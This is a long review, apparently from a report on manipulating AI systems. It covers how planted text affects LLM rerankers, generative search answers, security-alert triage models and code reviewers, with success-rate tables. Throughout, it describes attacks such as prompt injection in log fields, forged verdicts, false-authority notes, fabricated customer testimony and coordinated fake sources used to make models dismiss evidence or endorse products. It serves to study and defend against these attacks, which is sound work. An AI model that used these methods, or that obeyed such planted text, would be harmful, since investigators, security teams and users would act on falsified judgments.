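The smuggler would also have to guess the investigator's query. CRAFT builds each sentence around a known query and the documents that rank highest for it, and both product methods optimise for a particular shopping request. The smuggler could predict that an investigator will ask about shipments and payments, but not the wording of the questions or the competing documents. A command that redefines relevance has no such limit, because it instructs the model to rank the document above others whatever the query.

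### False documents and flattering style

An attacker who can add documents doesn't need to edit existing ones. In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write misleading articles about medical treatments. They showed the model three misleading articles on other questions and asked for a new one on the target question. This is few-shot prompting, in which a model learns a pattern from a few examples without training. The test covered 49 health questions with documents that human assessors had labelled helpful or harmful. On average, a generated article outranked about 90% of the helpful documents for its question.

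The examples contributed little to this. Telling GPT-4o, without examples, to write an article that took the false position did about as well, and reached 99% in one test. When GPT-4o assessed its own few-shot articles, it classified 85% as taking the false position for one set of questions, and only 68% for the other. None of the four rankers was a general-purpose language model. Two were older models trained for search, and two compared numerical representations of the query and the document.

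Rewritten or paraphrased versions of existing harmful documents usually outranked fewer than half of the helpful ones. The difference is probably because an article written to answer one question matches it more closely than a page written for some other purpose, whether or not the article is true. Bigdeli and colleagues do not report how articles written to answer the same questions accurately would have ranked, so their results can't separate any advantage of false content from the advantage of addressing the question directly.

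This should worry investigators more than the medical setting suggests. People involved in a crime seldom write clear, self-contained accounts of it. The shipping manager's real email, for example, mentions the crates only in passing. Someone who wants to frame a rival can plant a memo that describes the whole scheme in the terms an analyst would search for, and a ranker that scores close matches higher would tend to put that memo first.

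Changing only a text's style can also raise its score, at least when the model is judging quality. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on model judges, which are language models that grade other texts. A program chooses among eight changes of style, such as making an answer longer or altering its tone, and a second model rewrites the text while keeping its meaning. The program then uses the judge's new score to help choose the next change. It favours changes that have worked on similar texts, but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. With a limit of 25 interactions, more than 65% of the attacks raised the score, typically by 1 or 2 points on a 9-point scale.

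The program needs the judge's scores but not access to its internals. Each judge had its own weaknesses, and what worked on one did not readily carry over to another. A suspect who gets no feedback would therefore gain much less. The judges also graded chatbot answers and scientific papers, where style is arguably part of quality. A model asked only whether an email concerns machine parts should be less likely to reward good prose. The nearest equivalent in investigations is a system that scores incoming tips for credibility. A malicious tipster could try several wordings, though probably without learning the scores.

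### How far each kind of text moves a document

None of these experiments compares commands with fluent sentences on the same reranker with equal effort spent on each. The closest is StealthRank's comparison with an older method by Pfrommer and colleagues (2024), whose texts often openly demanded that the model promote the product. On one collection of products, giveaway words appeared in 60% to 73% of the older method's texts and in 10% to 43% of StealthRank's. StealthRank's texts ranked clearly better on two models and about the same on the other two, which suggests that open demands are unnecessary. But some StealthRank samples contain fragments that look like instructions to write a list, and the poor results in the re-test weaken the comparison further.

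Across studies, the commands look more effective than CRAFT's sentences. Setwise ranking makes many comparisons among small sets of documents, so a document that wins 99% of them should usually end up at or near the top. CRAFT's sentences moved at most 42% of mid-ranked passages into RankZephyr's top ten. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and starting positions.

The comparison also relies on ageing models. The newest model in these ranking studies is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and it did not respond to the fluent product text. Qian and colleagues and Yin and colleagues tried their commands on earlier models, and fixed commands rarely worked on newer ones in Canale's triage tests. Developers train models to resist planted commands, which could reduce the advantage that commands have in these studies. The same training would do little against a sentence that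 makes a document look relevant.

### Pushing a document down

Every attack described so far promotes a document that the attacker controls. A suspect will more often want to demote a document, and there is little evidence on attacks that do this.

Promoting a document pushes each document it overtakes down by only one place. With a cut-off of 20, an email at rank 12 falls below the cut-off only if at least nine documents overtake it. CRAFT assumes an attacker who edits a single document. Yin and colleagues gave the best demonstration of mass displacement by altering every irrelevant candidate, which showed that relevant documents can lose their places even when nobody has edited them. However, their experiment used commands, and none of these studies repeated it with fluent text.

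Attackers have also tried to lower competitors' rankings by disparaging them. Tang and colleagues mention earlier attack texts that claimed competing books contained offensive material, but give no figures for how far those books fell.

Lowering one's own document looks easier. CRAFT's review of earlier work describes Brittle-BERT, a method that inserts a few chosen tokens and can move a document sharply up or down. It worked on an older type of search model, and the insertions read so badly that a filter for unnatural language caught nearly all of them. Added text can also lower a document by accident. In StealthRank, a one-word change removed a product from the answer, and re-test averages fell as low as 7.3 out of ten. A smuggler could presumably lower a document on purpose with less effort by leaving out the words an analyst would search for, but these studies measured success by how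 far a document rose.

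## Rewriting documents for AI search, and whether the gains last

A high ranking gets a page into the model's input, but an AI search system may still ignore that page when it writes its answer and quote another at length. Much of the evidence on how rewriting a document changes a model's use of it comes from marketers' attempts to make answers favour their pages. Rewriting often works in the laboratory, and some of the gains have carried over to commercial systems, but the effect on any single page is hard to predict.

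### Measuring a share of the answer

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO*. They first needed a way to measure a page's visibility. A conventional search engine returns a list, so a page's position measures its visibility, but an AI answer may cite one page for half a sentence and another for three paragraphs.

Their simplest measure, word count, is the share of the answer's words that fall in sentences citing the page. If a sentence cites several pages, they divide its words equally. A second measure gives more weight to early sentences, which people are more likely to read:

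visibility = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/n) ÷ Σ |s|

The first sum covers the sentences that cite the page, and the second covers the whole answer. |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its place in the answer, and n is the number of sentences. If an answer has four sentences of equal length, and the first cites one page and the last cites another, both pages score 25% on word count. On the weighted measure, the first page scores about twice as much as the second, because the first sentence has a weight of e^(−1/4), or 0.78, and the last has a weight of e^(−1), or 0.37.

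For a third measure, a language model grades the cited material on qualities such as relevance, influence and how likely a reader is to click through.

Aggarwal and colleagues took queries from a benchmark of 10,000 and gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results for each. They picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it using one of nine methods, and compared the answers. The five pages' shares add up to 100, so any gain for one page reduces the others' combined share. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* tabulates the main results.

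| Change to the page | Share, weighted by position | Share, graded by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| More keywords from the query | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| Added citations | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| More fluent wording | 24.7 | 21.9 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 |

The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is a relative gain of 41%, and it is the main source of the claim that GEO raises visibility "by up to 40%". The claim means that a page already in the model's input took up more of the answer, though marketers often repeat it as a promise about ranking in ChatGPT. A second test, on the commercial AI search engine Perplexity, showed gains of up to 22% on the weighted measure and 37% on the graded one. But the researchers uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

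The gains also depended on a page's starting rank. With added citations, the fifth-ranked page gained 115% and the first-ranked page lost 30%.

### Why a statistic helps

The most plausible reason these additions work is that a model writing a sourced answer can extract and attribute a figure or quotation more easily than a general discussion. The additions don't have to be true for this to work, and Aggarwal and colleagues had no strong check on whether they were. When Kong and colleagues later applied the statistics method to 80 invented products, an automatic checker flagged all 80 descriptions for numbers that the products' specifications did not support. One description included an "18% improvement in heat retention". The method's prompt allows hypothetical data, so unsupported numbers are a normal result.

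An authoritative tone helps less, and *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* rates the evidence for it as weak and unstable. The survey finds much better support for addressing the question directly and appearing early in the input. In one set of experiments, models faced with conflicting documents favoured those that matched the question most explicitly, often over those with scientific references or a neutral tone. In another, which ran 252,000 trials on six models, relevance and position were the main influences on which source the answer cited first. Explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while formatting alone did little.

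Fixed recipes for rewriting documents tend to fail outside the setting they were developed in. In *C-SEO Bench*, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant improvement, none of them in question answering. In an online shopping test, ten of fifteen common recipes were neutral or harmful.

So a smuggler probably won't gain much by adding a confident tone or a few invented figures to an email about freight. Answering the investigator's question directly would help more, as it would in a ranking.

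### Optimisers that learn from the engine

Researchers have since replaced the recipes with programs that learn what a particular engine responds to. AutoGEO infers an engine's preferences from how the engine uses documents in its answers. AgenticGEO trains a substitute model to predict how the engine will react and uses the predictions to search for better rewriting strategies.

The most successful of these programs in live tests is CORE, which Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, first posted in February and revised in October. A language model drafts an argument for ranking the products in the order the attacker wants, and CORE appends it to the target product's description. CORE then gives the whole list to the model under attack and compares the resulting order with the desired one. The language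 model revises the draft and CORE tests it again, until the two orders are similar enough or the program runs out of attempts. In the main tests, the model under attack also did the drafting and revising.

The draft can be written as a shopper's reasoning or, in the past tense, as the account of a customer who bought the product and compared it with the alternatives. No such customer exists, so the second form is closer to forged testimony than to copywriting. It is also hard to spot by its style, since its perplexity stays near that of ordinary product text, about 30. A third version, which optimises a meaningless string on a smaller model, has a perplexity between 1,000 and 2,000.

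Jin and colleagues tested CORE on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, with lists of ten products from Amazon's search results. The target product was always last on the original list. Without CORE, it never reached the top five, because the models mostly kept the order they received. With the best version of the text, it came first in 80.3% of trials and in the top three in 86.6%.

The 80% is a rise from zero, and the starting figure was zero partly because the product was deliberately placed last. The test shows that added text can overcome a very bad position. It doesn't measure whether a search engine would have found the product, because the list was fixed in advance.

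### Found, cited and endorsed

A system that recognises a product may still not mention it, or may mention it without recommending it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes a study of 112 start-ups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about their category. Citations are also an imperfect guide, since an audit of four early AI search engines found that about a quarter of citations did not support the sentence they accompanied.

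In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the outcome that matters most to a user, whether the final answer recommends what the attacker is promoting. They call this endorsement. Their test environment, SearchGEO, stores real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaces up to three of the ten results with the attacker's pages. They tested 13 models on 308 cases each, including 44 without an attack. Further experiments brought the total to over 6,000.

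The overall endorsement rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The kind of attack mattered just as much:

| What the attacker changed | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden factual claim | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Search-result snippet only | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
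| Three apparently independent sources | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The dispute over commands and plain text has lacked a fair test, and the first two rows come close to one. Chen and colleagues put a factual claim and an instruction in the same hidden parts of the same page, so only the wording differed. On Gemini 3 Flash, the claim was eight times as effective as the instruction. Neither worked on most of the other models, so the comparison rests largely on one model. The stronger evidence is in the lower rows, where attacks that used visible claims and no commands succeeded far more often than hidden commands did.

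Adding sources increased endorsement only if the sources looked different. On Gemini 3 Flash, one, two and three apparently independent sources produced endorsement in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases. Repeating the same institutional page made almost no difference, and neither did moving the attacker's pages up or down the results. This last finding seems to conflict with the survey's view that position is one of the two strongest influences, but the two concern different outcomes. A model may cite the first page it reads and still base its recommendation on what several pages agree on.

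The resistant models avoided manipulation in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recognized signs of coordination among the planted pages and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini ran few searches, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on information from its training. That would help with questions about well-known medicines or banks, but not with questions about a seized mailbox, whose contents were not in the training data.

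A second experiment supports this worry. Chen and colleagues asked models which add-on program to install for an AI agent, and planted three sources praising one they had made up. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases, although it had looked nearly immune earlier. Claude never recommended it, but it also rejected the genuine product in eight of ten cases when there was no attack. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether unfamiliarity caused the change, but these add-ons are new and models have probably read little about them.

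Some attacks that failed by this measure still shifted the model's answers. With the chain of citations, 15% of the answers that did not go as far as a recommendation had moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim. A triage label or a yes-or-no verdict would not show such a shift.

These rates all assume that the attacker's pages are already in the results, as a suspect's own files often would be. A suspect could imitate the strongest attacks in the table with little effort by creating three documents that appear to come from different people, such as an invoice, a colleague's chat message and a customs form.

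### What happens outside the test environment

Most GEO tests skip the search stage, so they can miss cases where rewriting a page makes it less likely to be retrieved. *SAGEO Arena* included that stage, using a collection of about 171,000 documents, and found that rewriting the body text cut a page's presence in the first twenty results by about 9%, in the top ten after reranking by 16%, and in the final citations by 6%.

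*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* also warns that grades from a language model can be biased, especially when the same model rewrote the page and wrote the answer. Counting only the answers that contain citations also overstates how often a page is cited. In one study, 57.8% of ChatGPT runs never searched the web, so a page cited in 30% of the remaining answers would appear in about 13% of all answers.

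LIVE-GEO, the live test by Kong and colleagues, covered 80 invented brands in obscure product categories. A program filled in templates to give each brand an original description and seven reviews. Five rewriting strategies, including CORE and the statistics method, then each produced a rival version. The six versions of a product had identical specifications and were priced within 0.2% of the brand's base price. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had to open the pages and rank the versions. Five other models ranked the same texts without the web.

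If wording made no difference, each version would come first for about 17% of brands. CORE's version came first for 76% on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. On all three, the original had the worst average rank, so even a weak rewrite usually beat no rewrite, and this part of the gain survived.

The results for individual brands were much less stable. Any two of the three systems agreed on the best version for only 49% to 66% of brands. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the models that received the text directly, reversed the overall result by ranking the original first most often and giving CORE's version the worst average rank. A marketer who tested a page on Claude would have kept the original.

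Kong and colleagues also gave CORE help that its rivals lacked. When it failed to promote a product, they fed ChatGPT's live rankings back into the optimiser before freezing the texts. Three of the six researchers had also developed CORE. Neither fact explains why CORE did so well on Grok and Gemini, but a comparison by another team would be more convincing.

The results also depended heavily on how the links were presented. On ChatGPT, with equal prices, CORE's version came first for 94% of brands when its link was listed first and 74% when it was listed last. On Gemini, it won 82.5% of the time when the links were shuffled, but 29% when its link was first and 24% when it was last. Position alone is unlikely to explain this gap, since shuffling also puts some of CORE's links first or last. When ChatGPT received a single page for the brand and had to open the products from there, CORE's share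 fell from 76% to 46%.

The systems received the web addresses, much as an investigator's system receives files already collected. A suspect rarely gets feedback, so the four strategies without feedback are the better comparison. They improved on the original on average, but on the commercial systems each came first for no more than about 11% of brands.

### How long a gain lasts

The sources in AI answers change constantly. One study in the survey followed four engines for 45 days and compared the sources they cited using the Jaccard score, which divides the number of sources on both lists by the number on at least one. The daily scores were only about 0.34 to 0.42. Runs repeated within 24 hours overlapped just as little, so much of the change is random rather than a slow decline. Over two months, 18% of the pages in Google's AI summaries remained, compared with 45% of those in its ordinary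 results.

Website traffic data come closest to testing whether the gains last. One site optimised some of its pages for AI search. Its total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. In a statistical model, the optimisation accounted for a 1.8-fold increase. A stricter check, which looked for similar jumps when nobody had changed the pages, could not rule out chance. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* found no technique with a stable effect on discovery across platforms and over time.

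A publisher needs a gain that lasts for months, but a suspect may need the system to misjudge a document only once, when the agency processes the archive. The collection doesn't change after seizure, so the document faces no new competition. Randomness in the system's output still works against the suspect if the agency runs the same material several times and compares the results.

### State campaigns

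Governments now pay for similar work, and reporters have documented their plans much better than their results.

Baker and Bengani's Bloomberg report, *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (2026), gives the fullest account of the leaked Social Design Agency files. Bloomberg reviewed 73 files, some of which the Armenian outlet Fact Investigation Platform had reported on first. The operators called their programme Project 2026. A planning document for Germany listed 200,000 web pages as already created and set monthly goals of editing 100 articles and "training" six AI platforms with them. A proposal for Armenia described a copy of Wikipedia with invented crimes attributed to a leading politician.

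Some of this went beyond planning, as internet records confirmed that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots had existed. Bloomberg also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia that opposed the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Their hosting provider suspended them two days after the country's June 2026 election, which he won decisively. The agency measured its reach on social media, crediting one false story with 86 million views, but Baker and Bengani report no measurement of chatbots' answers.

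The Hanover Institute is easier to examine because its pages were public. It presented itself as an American think tank but apparently does not legally exist, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Piro, a New York production company, registered the site with the Justice Department as material it distributes for the Israeli government. Between August 6 and 14, 2026, the site published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words. All but one of the headlines opened with the kind of question people type into a chatbot. For *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through an AI-text detector, which flagged all of them, 11 with high confidence.

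The reports cite sources such as the World Bank and Amnesty International, and they are slanted mostly through framing. The Guardian counted 55 reports that attribute casualty or aid figures to "a party to the events", which makes every figure look doubtful. Wu and Saxena describe a very similar method, in which sourced but one-sided passages sway the answer.

The official paperwork is vaguer about the purpose, referring to "factual, source-supported informational materials", according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (2026). Piro says it was hired to counter misinformation with verifiable facts, and Israel's foreign ministry denies conducting influence operations in the United States. But the intention to influence chatbots is hard to doubt, because Piro's website advertises content designed for how language models evaluate credibility,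 and a contract with another firm in the same campaign promises websites that will "deliver GPT framing results".

There is less evidence of an effect. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT for the institute's new research, the answer linked to four reports and included a warning about controversy over the institute's funding and purpose. Because the question named the institute, it tested whether ChatGPT recognized the institute, not whether someone asking about Gaza would receive Hanover's framing.

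The older sites in the campaign, run by Brad Parscale's firm Clock Tower X, appeared 294 times in the July index of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. Drop Site, in an investigation summarised by Responsible Statecraft, concluded that Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini had absorbed material from the sites and that other chatbots often cited them. This is the best evidence of an effect so far, but it doesn't show how much the answers changed, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a chatbot learned something in training or found it by searching.

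The campaign's own testing is weaker evidence because it used a simulated AI platform. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), a partner firm built the platform and nine websites, then checked whether the platform drew on the sites. The results apply to real products only to the extent that the simulation matches them.

SearchGEO suggests that the Russian plan for many sites that refer to each other should work better than a hundred reports on one site. The plan resembles the chain of citations, which was the most effective attack on average. The hundred reports cover many questions, but for any one question they are still a single source. Nobody has shown that the agency built the network well enough to get it into search results.

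### One third or one twentieth

In 2025 NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues, in the Misinformation Review, put the rate close to 5%. The Cipher Brief presents the two figures together, but they measure rather different things.

NewsGuard's audits test chatbots on false claims already in circulation. They present each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. The last two wordings push the chatbot towards the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues recorded failures mostly in data voids, so their overall failure rate depends on how many of their questions fell in those voids.

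Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 40% of its answers to obscure or leading questions and in 1% of its answers to all others. An audit of this chatbot would produce a rate of about 5% if a tenth of the questions were obscure or leading, and about 32% for the same chatbot if four-fifths were.

An earlier NewsGuard audit supports this explanation. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes an audit from a year before, in which the rate was also about a third, although the falsehoods came from fake local news sites created in Moscow. Two audits are weak evidence, but a similar result for different sites suggests that the figure partly reflects how NewsGuard tests. The chatbots in the two 2025 studies may also have differed. Putting both sets of questions to the same chatbots in the same week would show how much of the gap remains.

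Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users read Russian falsehoods, because that depends on what they ask. The two sides disagree less about the cause than about the numbers. Sadeghi, who works for NewsGuard, later published an article, *AI and Data Voids*, about how propagandists exploit gaps in online information.

### Data voids and an analyst's questions

Some data voids, meaning subjects with little credible coverage, are permanent. Others last only a few hours, such as when news breaks and reliable outlets haven't yet reported it. A former American official told Baker and Bengani that companies may lack staff who can catch manipulated sources in smaller languages.

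The Cipher Brief recounts an investigation by Chinese state television in which researchers used a commercial tool to post many fake reviews and rankings online of the Apollo-9, a fictitious fitness tracker. Because the product didn't exist, the fakes had no genuine reviews to compete with. Chatbots recommended the tracker within hours, and some still did a day after the programme exposed the fraud. The account gives no success rate, and the broadcaster had an interest in a striking result. Still, the chatbots had to find the pages themselves, which most of the experiments above did not require.

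Analysts who work from public sources often ask questions that only a few web pages may cover, such as who owns a small freight company in Yerevan or what happened at a border post last night. An attacker needs to add only a few more pages to mislead them. The attacker must guess the subject but not the exact wording of the query, since a search on such an obscure subject will probably return nearly every page about it.

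A seized mailbox is nearly all void, and the model also has no earlier knowledge to check the documents against. Unlike on the web, outsiders can't add anything after the seizure, so a suspect can't respond to the investigation, but nobody else can fill the gap either. ChatGPT was linking to the Hanover Institute's critics within two weeks of the first report on the institute, whereas no journalist will add a correction to the smuggler's email about the crates. The nearest equivalent to a correction is a record that the smuggler didn't write, such as the port's log.

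## Getting a document dismissed or crowded out

A document can disappear from an investigation without anyone deleting it if a model labels it harmless at triage and the system closes it, or if other documents push it below the ranking cut-off.

### Ten places in a list of 1,000

Suppose a search returns 1,000 documents and the analyst reads the first 20. The shipping manager's email has a relevance score of 0.71 and ranks 15th. Scores in a long list are often close together, so if vaguer wording lowers the email's score to 0.69, ten more documents may rank above it. It would then rank 25th, and the analyst would not read it, just as if it had ranked 900th or the manager had deleted it.

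The result is the same if the email's score doesn't change and an accomplice adds ten documents that score 0.72. Examining the email would reveal no manipulation, because nobody has touched it.

Average changes in score or rank are a poor measure of suppression, because a tiny fall can exclude a document just above the cut-off, while a large fall can leave a higher-ranked document above it.

Dismissal doesn't depend on neighbouring documents, so an attacker needs to give the model a reason to ignore the item itself.

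### False authority in security logs

Most of the evidence on dismissal comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for intrusions. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the kind of logs these teams collect. They generated 200 logs for each condition, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing or attempts to break into a database. In each malicious log, they added text to one field that an outsider can fill in, such as the name of the visitor's browser. The model then labelled the log, summarised it or recommended a response.

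The planted text was of four kinds. Direct overrides were commands to disregard the model's instructions. Notes with false authority were written as if by a security administrator who had approved the entry. Forged structure imitated the end of the log and added a ready-made verdict after it. The fourth kind, commands disguised as encoded text, never worked and is left out of the table. The four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three tasks made 48 conditions. The table gives the share of malicious logs for which the planted text succeeded.

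| Task and planted text | No defence | Marked fields | Keyword filter | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label: forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary: direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
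| Advice: direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Advice: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice: forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

"Marked fields" puts tags around each field and describes the contents as untrusted data in the prompt. The keyword filter also removes suspicious phrases. "Fixed answers" combines marked fields with a short list of permitted answers. The average attack success rate across all tasks and texts fell from 27% without a defence to 12% with fixed answers. Differences of less than about 7 to 9 percentage points could be due to chance.

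The summaries failed in a way that is easy to overlook. Forged structure spoiled 96% of them when there was no defence, but Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit "benign" label among them. The summaries left out the attack, softened it or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that looked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. (One published example does describe the traffic as classified benign, so the count presumably covers only formal labels.)

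None of the 48 conditions used untouched logs, so there is no direct measure of how often the model overlooks an attack in them. The disguised commands are a rough substitute, and their success rate of zero suggests that GPT-4o-mini would seldom miss these rather obvious attacks in untouched logs.

These results are mixed evidence for covert manipulation. The notes with false authority contained a claim that somebody had approved the entry, but also an instruction to label it benign. The forged structure contained a verdict for the model to repeat, which works much like an instruction. Still, direct overrides also contained an instruction to label the entry benign and never succeeded, so the false claim of approval probably accounts for much of the notes' effect. However, developers may have trained the model specifically to resist the override's well-known wording.

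Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple program to imitate the model, based on earlier published attacks. It predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of malicious logs when no defense was used, but in the real test they hid none. Older success rates for commands, including those for ranking, may therefore be too high.

### Attacks that a model closes by mistake

Models also dismiss real attacks when nobody has deceived them, so a test of deception needs that error rate as its baseline. Canale measured this rate in a simulated company network with 26 types of attack and many innocent events that resemble them. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts. A language model then read each alert, with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close it as benign.

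Canale used two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 4. Each removed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 33 a day to about 3. But of the 39 attacks the detection software had found, Flash-Lite closed every alert for 17 (44%) and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%). The models closed a larger share of the individual alerts that showed an attack (31 of 59 for Flash-Lite and 21 of 59 for Gemini 4), but some attacks had a second alert that stayed open.

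A tenth of the fields that intruders could write to contained stock commands. These had almost no effect in separate tests, so nearly all the losses were ordinary errors.

Letting the model look for more evidence doesn't necessarily help. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs of AI agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded intrusion and let them search the surrounding logs. The designs missed 40% to 70% of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty result as a reason to close the alert, though it showed only that one search had found nothing.

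Asking an agent to review its own decision led to more errors. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. A redesign by Tsegai and colleagues, which requires stronger evidence before dismissing an alert, missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, so the errors are not inherent in the models. The test was narrow, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules that detect the scanning of web servers.

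A smuggler could benefit from the same mistake without writing anything false. If the email is the only document on the laptop that mentions the crates, and the details are on a phone that investigators never find, a search for corroboration will return nothing.

### Cover stories in alerts

Canale then measured what planted text adds to these errors. When every field the intruder controlled contained a fixed command, Flash-Lite closed one case because of the text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of the text.

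In the test with cover stories, another model played the intruder. It wrote text for the fields an intruder controls, such as a command line or the justification for emergency access. It saw only the verdict and tried again if the case stayed open.

| | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without planted text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Remaining cases attacked | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one try | 22% | 17% |
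| Closed within four tries | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight tries | 56% | not tested |

The successful texts described routine maintenance or testing, often with a ticket number or the name of a team that had supposedly approved it. A spending limit stopped the Gemini 4 test after 28 cases and four tries, so the fair comparison is 37% against 17%. The 17% is only four cases, and some of those may be chance, since about 10% of verdicts in the earlier comparison with fixed commands changed for reasons unrelated to the text.

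Most individual attempts failed, and the model called the case malicious in more than 80% of those failures. It isn't clear that a failed story made things worse for the attacker, because this percentage covers only cases that the model had already declined to close.

The prompt's warning that every field is untrusted data stops the model from obeying commands planted in them, but the model still has to judge whether a cover story is credible. If it discounts everything in the fields an intruder can write to, it also loses evidence it needs to recognise the intrusion. The problem is worse for the shipping manager's email because the suspect wrote all of it, so a model told to disregard the suspect's text would have nothing to assess.

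Repeated tries raised the success rate on Flash-Lite from 22% to 56%. The increase may come from learning, chance or both, because each retry gave the attacker more information as well as another attempt. Either way, an attacker has to see the verdicts to know which text to keep. An attacker with only one attempt would probably have a success rate closer to the first-try figures.

### Claims of an audit that never happened

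The main evidence against this concern comes from tests on software. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and asked eight models to find the flaws. Each program also had a version with comments, which are notes to human readers that don't affect how a program runs. The comments claimed that a security team had already approved the code, cited invented ticket numbers, or stated that some other system blocked the danger.

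The false comments made no significant difference to any model. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws in the bare code and 94% with the comments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 92% in both cases. Three openly available models found only 53% to 72% in the bare code, but the comments misled them no more than the others. With the comments added, the eight models together missed 48 flaws they had found in the bare code and found 53 they had missed.

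The statistical test Thornton used, McNemar's exact test, looks only at the programs where the result changed. If the comments had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. DeepSeek Chat had the most lopsided result that was still consistent with chance, with one flaw newly missed and five newly found. The probability that six tosses split at least that unevenly is:

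p = 2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.22

The lowest p-value for any model was well above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the change in that model's results went against the attacker. More elaborate comments, which named reviewers or cited real security standards, did no better on the 30 programs where Thornton tried them.

The study would almost certainly have detected a drop of ten points, but could have missed one of five. The scoring may also have hidden some successful manipulations. A program counted a flaw as found if the answer contained a keyword for it, so a model that repeated the comment's denial of the flaw could get credit for finding it. An audit of 14 answers to the elaborate comments found one such case. Some comments also told the model not to report the flaw, so the study partly tested whether models follow commands.

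The results probably differ from Canale's partly because a code reviewer can check the comment against the program. If the comment calls a database query safe and the next line shows that it isn't, the reviewer doesn't need to know whether an audit took place. A model reading an alert sees traces of an action but often has no record that would disprove the stated reason for it.

The other difference is that Thornton wrote each comment in advance and never revised it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested the effect of tailoring comments in *ALIBI*, a code-review study that shares its name with the malware study described earlier. A single fixed comment saying that the dangerous value was safe changed 3% to 17% of correct verdicts on four systems that look for flaws. An attacking model then read each system's explanation of the flaw and wrote comments to answer it, trying ten styles and revising each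 comment up to five times. At least one comment succeeded for 91% to 100% of the flaws.

Part of that rise comes from the number of attempts. Each system received up to 60 versions of a comment, and a system that changed its verdict at random 5% of the time would clear 95% of flawed programs at least once in 60 tries. But chance is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the systems often repeated the invented facts as their reasons. The most effective comments made claims about code or test results that the system couldn't see, so it couldn't check them against the program it had. Fake step-by-step analyses succeeded most often, at 81%, and plain notes reached 69%. Fake test results reached only 46%, partly because passing a test doesn't prove that a flaw is absent.

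Instructing models to ignore comments had mixed results. In Thornton's study, the instruction cut the number of newly missed flaws on the commercial models from 14 to 4. In *ALIBI*, it reduced the attacker's final success on one system from 96% to 42% but left the other three above 93%. Those systems often cited the instruction, then treated the comment's claim as fact.

Thornton tested newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, while the systems in *ALIBI* used small specialised models or versions of GPT-4o. This may partly explain the difference in results, though Thornton's weaker models resisted fixed comments as well as the stronger ones did. Together, the two studies suggest that generic reassurance has little effect, while a specific claim the model cannot check can be very effective.

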